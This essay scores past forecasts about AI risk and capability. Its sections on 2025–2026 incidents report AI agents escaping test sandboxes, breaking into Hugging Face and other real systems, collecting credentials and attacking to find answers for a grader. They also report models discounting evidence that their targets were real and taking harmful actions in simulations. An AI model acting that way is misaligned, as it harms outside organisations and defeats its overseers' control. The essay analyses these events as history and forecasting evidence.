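The risk reading is the easiest to satisfy. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the most-cited researchers already gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8% in 2013, so if expert worry about the distant future is enough, Musk's claim was true before he made it. For the claim to be informative, the risk must have grown between 2014 and 2024 and must be fairly near.

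Concern about the dangers of AI had grown, judging by what people spent on addressing them. By Bostrom's count, perhaps six people worked full time on controlling superintelligence in 2014. By November 2024, Britain and the United States had government institutes for testing advanced models, and developers were paying for tests of whether their products could help make weapons.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published a year after Musk's ten-year limit, comes close to a direct answer. It considers whether the company's models might take harmful actions of their own accord that later contributed to a catastrophe, and judges the risk in the summer of 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". That estimate covers only one company and one kind of danger, and misuse would add to the total. It seems reasonable to conclude that the overall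 risk was no longer negligible in November 2024, though nobody could prove it.

| Reading | Mid-November 2019 | Mid-November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Event, general AI only | Not true | False |
| Event, narrow AI included | Doubtful, with Myanmar as the best case | Arguably true, with military targeting as the best case |
| Capability, general AI only | Not true | Probably false, perhaps by six to eight months |
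| Risk | Probably not true | Probably true |

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Less than a year after Musk's ten-year limit passed, a general-purpose AI system was used in a serious attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

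This is good evidence for the capability reading, although it happened ten months after Musk's ten years ended. It has little to do with escape, because spies chose the targets and used Claude as a tool. Other people have tried to misuse Claude since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

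#### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several AI models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone outside the test, but they got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The models obtained some private data and the credentials to several internal systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

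OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Its agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't grasp what it meant. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised access. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public without knowing who was responsible.

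OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement, on 21 July. The broadcaster DW used the phrase "went rogue" in its headline (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By late August, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot" for the world.

#### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, among test records that its first check had missed. In every case the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

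Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database, and four separate runs attacked the same target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers installed within about an hour, then used data from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which means giving a model the right aims and limits. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it had also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, and later walked the letter back. By September, after more tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*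 (2026) called the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned. It said the models had tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

The result of one of those tests is especially hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points within its own incident, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possibility of harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models hid their actions or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

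Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Was this the feared escape?

Musk doubted that AI companies could prevent bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". OpenAI's incident resembles this in that the company had tried to keep its models off the internet, but they got there anyway without anyone asking them to, and the people in charge took weeks to find out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describe the agents as breaking loose.

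The agents also behaved much as one would expect from Bostrom's argument. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the whole group. Most already had the correct answer to their test question, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the marking program would require further proof. They were mistaken, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has the same problem because it can never be sure that it has counted correctly.

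In 2014, a developer on LessWrong insisted that a programmer can build an agent that never wants to leave its box. The break-in also suggests that such an agent could still leave in pursuit of another goal. OpenAI's agents seem to have left only to look for answers to a task that most of them couldn't do honestly. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the break-in, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

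These incidents were a small version of what Musk feared, but the differences are large. Musk wrote about superintelligences, and these models were not superintelligent. Escape usually means that a program copies itself to other computers and keeps running where its makers can't stop it. Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself out in the first three cases. OpenAI still controlled its model, so it could end the incident by stopping the test runs and locking the model away. The harm was some stolen data, a lot of repair work and a difficult month for several security teams, far below either threshold for a catastrophe.

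The incidents also came after Musk's outer limit of ten years. Anthropic's earliest known case was 14 months late, OpenAI's first unauthorised connection 18 months late, and the break-in at Hugging Face 20 months late, an error of 12% to 17% on a ten-year forecast. A LessWrong reader with a technical background had written in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet "any time soon". Musk and the reader were both partly right. But it is much easier to find an event that resembles a vague prediction afterwards than to name the event in advance, so the small error makes Musk's forecast look more accurate than it was.

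### How evaluators rated the danger in 2026

The incidents made governments and companies take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. In September 2026 the US Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where the president of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. The two companies were competing closely, so they would not have slowed down over a risk they considered negligible.

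Their formal ratings were still low. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" that August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed this estimate in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safety measures. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

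A risk rating that depends on models' limited ability becomes less reassuring as they grow more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to manage. It again judged the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

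The October review was light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. There is also no agreed way to measure this kind of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that abilities that could undermine human control had improved in tests, but that the evidence was too thin to show whether they would lead to a real loss of control. Some insiders were far more worried about the longer run. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such estimate that September. None of this makes the event reading true, even two years late, but it makes the risk reading hard to dispute by the end of 2026.

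### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast that comes with a probability. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The table applies it to forecasts of a disaster caused by general AI before mid-November 2024. No such disaster happened, so *o* is 0.

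| Chance the forecaster gave | Actual score, with no disaster | Score if there had been one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

Musk gave no probability, so he could have almost any of these scores. Reading "risk" as a 10% chance gives him an excellent 0.01, while reading "10 years at most" as 95% gives him 0.90, close to the worst possible.

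Even with a clear probability, one outcome can't show who was the better forecaster. Suppose the true chance of a disaster was 10%. A forecaster who said 10% was exactly right, but nine times out of ten there is no disaster, and then someone who said 0% gets a better score. The score favours the right answer only on average. If the true chance is *p*, the average score works out as

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

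The first part is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and the second is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. Here luck adds 0.09 to both scores. The person who said 0% gets a penalty of only 0.01, so their average score is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the other forecaster.

A gap that small takes many forecasts to show up. Over ten separate forecasts of this kind, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the events happens and the person who always said 0% still looks better. It would take about 144 forecasts for the expected gap to be twice its typical random variation. Those forecasts would also have to be independent, and forecasts about AI mostly aren't, because one breakthrough can make dozens come true together.

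The Brier score also treats an event that happens 14 months late the same as one that never happens. This can give the better score to the forecaster whose date was further off. A curve through Shane Legg's figures from 2011 gave a 36% chance of human-level AI by November 2024, which scores 0.13, while the most-cited researchers' 10% scores 0.01 (lower is better). But Legg's middle date was 2028 and theirs was 2050. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Legg will have been two years out and they 20, even though they scored better on the question about 2024.

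### Musk's later dates

Musk's later predictions are easier to check because most concern how capable AI will be. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. He added that this "doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get unstable or weird. In 2014 he had not separated what AI could do from whether it would cause a disaster.

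| When he spoke | Event predicted | Date given or implied | Distance | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A risk of something seriously dangerous happening | November 2019, or November 2024 at most | 5 to 10 years | Depends on the reading |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Before July 2025 | Under 5 years | Missed |
| May 2022 | AGI | By 2029 | About 7 years | Open |
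| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | 1 to 2 years | Missed |
| April 2026 | AI smarter than any human | As soon as 2027 | 8 to 20 months | Open |

The two misses need a small qualification, because by late 2026 AI had overtaken the best people in some fields, including parts of mathematics. Musk's wording requires it to have done so in every field, which it had not.

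Between July 2020 and April 2026, Musk's date for AI that is smarter than people moved from 2025 to 2027, a slip of about two years in just under six. If he had followed the old pattern, in which human-level AI is always about 20 years away, the date would have slipped by nearly six years. He has been too early each time, but the predicted date has been getting closer.

The comparison is rough because Musk kept changing the event he was predicting. "Vastly smarter than humans" is a higher standard than AGI, which may partly explain why the 2022 forecast looks odd beside the others. Of the four later forecasts, it has the longest gap between the forecast and the predicted date. Musk also worded it cautiously, saying he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Ray Kurzweil had been giving the same year for decades, so Musk may have picked it up from him.

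Musk's incentives also changed. In 2014 he was warning about other people's AI. Since 2023 he has had his own AI company, xAI, which had to persuade investors that enormous spending would soon pay off, and predicting AGI within one or two years helps with that. One reader of *Musk on AGI Timeframes* found his 2029 forecast much less convincing because his five-year forecast had failed. But he made the 2029 forecast before he had xAI to promote, and it leaves the most time for AGI to arrive.

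## How have the longer-range claims of Hawking, Gates and the sceptics fared?

Hawking, Gates and the sceptics mostly made claims about the coming decades or centuries, so nobody can settle all of them yet. The best check on most of these claims is how far AI had advanced by the end of 2026.

### What AI could do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how experts certified the proof as correct the next day. They used two independent tools to confirm that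 it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a subtly different one, then ran it through several checking programs written by different people.

People will take longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported no errors in the proof's 175,187 files. But two days after the release, his guide for human readers was a 265-page draft that still relied on thirteen steps it did not prove.

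AI agents had also become good at long software tasks. METR rates them by the length of task they can finish, measured by the time a person would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

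Agents did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary office work may be closer to these tasks than to a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own records of how their staff used AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long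 as Google's.

AI was also speeding up AI research. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

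#### How far apart the forecasters were

Four forecasts from November 2026 show how widely informed people disagreed about what would come next.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
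| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind researcher | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

Christiano's figure comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

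Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI finds more efficient ways to use a company's fixed supply of chips and data, which produces better AI, which finds further efficiencies. If the loop continues through many rounds, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to consider this likely within three years.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explained that AI's sudden success in mathematics had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replied that AI companies need such questions less than mathematicians do, because they mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and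 a machine can test that thousands of times. His reply is convincing for small improvements, but weaker if the next big advance needs a new idea about what to test, which is where METR found models lacking.

### Hawking's hundred years

Hawking died in March 2018. His forecast that computers were likely to overtake people within 100 years runs until May 2115. AI can now outdo the best mathematicians at some kinds of proof, but Hawking was talking about intelligence in general, and the results on judgement suggest that AI hasn't overtaken people overall.

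If Patel is right, it will happen about 15 years into Hawking's century, and if Erdil's median date is right, about 25 years in. Either way, Hawking would have been correct with at least 75 years to spare, which shows how little he risked by naming such a distant limit. A forecaster who spreads a prediction evenly over 100 years gives each year a 1% chance, compared with 5% for one who spreads it over 20 years. If the event falls inside both periods, the forecaster who chose 20 years deserves about five times as much credit.

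Hawking's limit contradicted the quarter of AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll who thought superintelligence would never come, and Brooks, who expected centuries of work before AI became dangerous. But the limit couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to prepare in 2015 or in 2050.

Computing for AI grew much faster than Moore's law, the trend Hawking relied on. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. That is at least a million-fold over ten years, against 32-fold under Moore's law. Chips improved, but companies also bought far more of them, and Hawking's argument didn't account for this increase in spending.

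### Gates's predictions for 2025

Gates gave vision, speech understanding and translation ten years to become "very good", and all three met the deadline of January 2025.

Vision was the clearest success. The winner of the last ImageNet contest, in 2017, had an error rate of about 2.3%, less than half the estimated human rate. That year, Microsoft reported that its speech system got 5.1% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded phone calls, about as many as professional transcribers. In February 2018, three years into his ten-year forecast, Gates told Reddit users that vision and speech were "largely solved" (Reid, 2018, *Bill Gates Reveals The Technological Advance He's Looking Forward To*).

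That was a little generous for speech. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. A doctor dictating notes would want greater accuracy, but most people would still call the program very good.

Translation took longest. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to judge whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Large language models have since closed much of the gap with human translators for widely spoken languages, though they remain weaker in languages with little written text. The 2024 report on the main annual machine translation (MT) contest is titled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".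 Gates had predicted only that translation would be "very good", so his prediction was correct.

The robots did not meet the deadline. Gates had written that picking fruit and moving a hospital patient would be "solved", and neither was.

Several companies had built fruit-picking robots by then. Abundant Robotics provided the first commercial apple harvest by robot in New Zealand in 2019, then closed two years later. Growers kept hiring people. The US government approved about 385,000 seasonal farm jobs for foreign workers in the 2024 fiscal year, up from about 117,000 ten years earlier. Those jobs cover all kinds of farm work, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that robotic fruit picking was not a solved problem.

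Robots have made less progress at moving patients. In February 2015, a month after Gates's answer, the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented Robear, a 140-kilogram robot with a bear's face that could lift a person out of bed. It never went on sale. More than eleven years later, Rodney Brooks looked for a robot that could help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, and wrote that there was still no demonstration of even one of these that "works again and again" (Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Brooks runs a robot company and thinks little of his rivals' humanoid robots, but his claim would be easy to refute if a hospital were using such a robot.

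On the generous reading, Gates's prediction about robots extends to 2045, and it may still come true by then. Erdil expected AI to be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed during 2027.

Gates seems to have underestimated how hard touch is for robots. A robot can see an apple fairly easily, but to pick it, the robot has to reach around the leaves and pull without bruising the fruit. A patient is heavier, moves and can be hurt. Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to do well on adult reasoning tests, but very hard to give them the physical skills of a one-year-old. By 2018 Gates was more careful, calling robotic movement and handling "another frontier" on which experts disagreed.

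### Did machines take the jobs first?

Gates was right that job losses would not be dramatic within ten years. The American unemployment rate was 5.7% in January 2015 and 4.0% in January 2025.

Gates's longer-range prediction, that AI would affect jobs first and become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later, has done badly. If it were right, the effect on jobs would be large by now and concern about AI's intelligence would still be far off.

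Studies from 2025 found only a modest effect on employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption across the whole American labour market in October 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. These results can all be true, because a loss of jobs among young programmers barely changes a national average.

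They also came before the strongest agents, so the picture may have changed during 2026. Gates thought it would. In August he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on what AI might do to American workers, according to CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs*. But he still put the worst of the upheaval in the future, describing it as one that "we are about to enter", as quoted by Pringle (2026) in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*.

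Gates described the danger as already present in an interview on the podcast Decoder on 22 October 2026. He called AI the most dangerous technology people had ever invented and said its abilities had crossed a critical threshold in the past year. 虎嗅网's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up, includes long extracts. The interview took place nine years before 2035, the earliest date his 2015 answer reasonably supports, and less than four years after ChatGPT first made a capable AI available on ordinary office computers.

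In Gates's defence, he was talking about superintelligence in 2015, whereas most of his fears in 2026 concern people who remove a model's safeguards and use it for hacking or to make biological weapons. This defence is only partly fair, because he also warned in the interview that models may learn to deceive people or leave their test environments to get a high score, which is very close to the conflict of goals he described to Steven Levy in 2015.

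Gates had pictured machines taking over work in warehouses and hospital wards long before they were intelligent enough to be a worry. Instead, AI research was one of the first jobs they began to take, because AI improved fastest at work with answers a computer can check, and AI research includes a lot of that work. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Patel noted.

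### Autonomous weapons

The open letter of July 2015 forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", which would ordinarily mean by July 2025.

The most famous possible use of an autonomous weapon came in Libya, less than five years after the 2015 open letter on such weapons. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. Drones had pursued the convoys, and the panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. It said that the attackers had programmed such weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

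The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, although news reports announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. The panel described remotely controlled drones and autonomous weapons together, and did not specify which of them hit anyone. The manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator must press a button before the drone attacks. The panel's report is therefore good evidence that armies had a weapon that could choose its own targets by 2020, but it only weakly supports the claim that the weapon had killed on its own.

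Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides responded with drones that finish the attack by themselves. The pilot picks a tank on the screen, software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

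A person still chooses the target in these attacks, so they don't meet the letter's definition. Another Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, may meet it. In October 2023 its makers told New Scientist that it could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment and had attacked on a small scale without human oversight. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed those strikes, and the company had a commercial interest in making the claim.

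The 2015 letter's signatories predicted only that autonomous weapons would be feasible, and they were right. Arguably, one that met their definition already existed. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, without human approval. But the signatories had something harder in mind, since their example was a quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria. The Kargu-2 came closer to that, since its makers had advertised face recognition. The remaining dispute is about whether armies have let such weapons decide whom to attack, which the signatories did not forecast.

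### Brooks's centuries

Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. No AI catastrophe has occurred in the first twelve years, but most people who disagreed with him didn't expect one that soon either.

Leading chatbots now have several of the abilities he listed as missing. For example, they can all explain in conversation why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and what would follow if that were wrong. Companies produced these abilities together, rather than one by one, by training networks on most of the text they could find.

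Brooks also thought that a dangerous AI would have to handle objects better than people do. He was right that the physical world is difficult for machines, and robots are still far from that level. But he was wrong to make this skill a condition of danger, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need it.

Brooks's forecast that AI might, with great luck, have the intentionality of a lizard by 2044 is harder to judge. In philosophy, *intentionality* means being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. John Searle argued that no program has this merely by running, however well it behaves, and on his view AI may have made no progress at all. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does. On that view, an agent that spends days on a software project surpassed a lizard some time ago.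 Brooks didn't say which view he took, and an agent that breaks into people's computers does them the same harm on either view.

#### The yearly scorecard

Unlike almost everyone else in this debate, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to mark them. The list, published on 1 January 2018, covers AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and he said he would mark it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. Each prediction has a date by which he expected the event, a date before which he thought it would not happen, or the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

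The list shows that he has mostly kept his views. He predicted that AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would not come before 2030, and that a robot would not seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He did not expect a robot with any real idea of its own existence in his lifetime. In *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026), he still insists that matching a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine".

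Brooks has also admitted mistakes. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a section on what surprised him and what he had missed. In the summer of 2026 he retired the long tables and marked seven predictions early, because too little time remained for their outcomes to change. He now thinks several of his dates were too optimistic, including those for robots that help the elderly and for people on Mars. He will mark the rest when they fall due, along with the five predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which run to 2036.

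Two features of Brooks's scorecard make his record look better than it is. First, he judges his own predictions, and he has a separate category for things that resemble the predicted event but fall short of what people had promised. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis there because people can still intervene remotely when a car has trouble. The distinction is reasonable, but it tends to work in his favour. Second, most of his open predictions are only that something won't happen before a certain year. His prediction that no dog-like robot will arrive before 2048 would count as correct even if one didn't arrive until 2100.

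His nearest miss was his expectation that no laboratory would demonstrate, before 2023, a conversational program that keeps track of a long context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and millions of people were using it within days. It is debatable whether it avoided obvious patterns, but it was already a public product. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories about the end of the deep learning era. Such stories did appear, but deep learning's biggest successes came soon afterwards.

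### Ng's Mars

Ng treated evil AI and overpopulation on Mars as about equally remote. By December 2026 nobody had set foot on Mars, and Brooks thinks a permanent colony won't exist before 2036. In the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to make their models safer. If Ng was forecasting which problem would become practical first, or how far apart they were, his forecast has failed.

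Ng's evidence, the weakness of Baidu's translation software, is also out of date. Such software has since become very good while still using neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without the significantly different algorithms he thought human-level AI would need. He was right that people learn from far less, and AI's need for so much text remains a weakness. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence soon, listed it among the current limitations he thinks faster research will remove (Patel).

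Ng has defended his position several times since. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt their smaller competitors. That December he described trying to make GPT-4 kill everyone. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that people cause most of them. However he worded the request, it never used the command. This was a fair test of one model in an obviously artificial situation. Later models with more freedom to act have been less reassuring. Mythos 5, for example, took severely harmful actions in most of Anthropic's simulated runs.

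The best defence of Ng is that he said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Much of today's safety work consists of testing language models, and none worth testing existed in 2015. Still, some early work proved useful, such as the method of training systems on people's preferences that Christiano helped to develop.

### Who has changed their mind

Gates has changed his position the most. In March 2023, after seeing an OpenAI model pass an advanced biology exam, he wrote that AGI could be a decade or a century away and that the latest breakthroughs had not brought it substantially closer. Two months later he signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In August 2026 he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". He now wants governments to require safety checks on the most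 capable models, because a company that stopped on its own would fall behind its competitors.

Suleyman called the fear of killer robots preposterous in 2015, but in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he argued that AI and synthetic biology could lead to catastrophe unless people found a way to contain them, which he admitted looked close to impossible. He still rejects the idea of machines with feelings. In August 2025, by then in charge of AI at Microsoft, he wrote that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. Gates said in his October 2026 interview that he fully agreed, and criticised Anthropic for encouraging its models to behave like people.

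Hassabis is still concerned about AI but has shortened his timeline. In 2015 he said that technology worth worrying about was "many, many decades away". In 2023 he signed the same statement as Gates, and in April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AGI was five to ten years off. LeCun, who signed no such statement, told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

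Etzioni pointed out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test. Less than five years later, in September 2019, Aristo, a program from his own Allen Institute, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade test, excluding those with diagrams. He had also rated full AI within 25 years as less likely than a devastating asteroid. That period ends in December 2039, almost exactly Erdil's median date for full automation, and Erdil is the most cautious of the current forecasters. If Erdil is right, the chance of full AI within Etzioni's 25 years was closer to one in two than to one in four million.

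Etzioni remained sceptical. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", early signs such as fully self-driving cars, so that people would have time to react before AI became dangerous. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk. He was more worried about faked pictures and recordings, and in 2024 he ran TrueMedia, a non-profit that helped journalists detect them during the American election.

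Wozniak has gone back and forth. By early 2018 he was telling audiences that he no longer agreed with Musk and Hawking, because machines that beat people at particular tasks still didn't think as people do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 he signed another calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Five months later he complained that AI disappointed him and that he hardly used it. He can consistently find today's chatbots poor and fear what might replace them, but he sounds much less certain than in 2015, when he said "no question".
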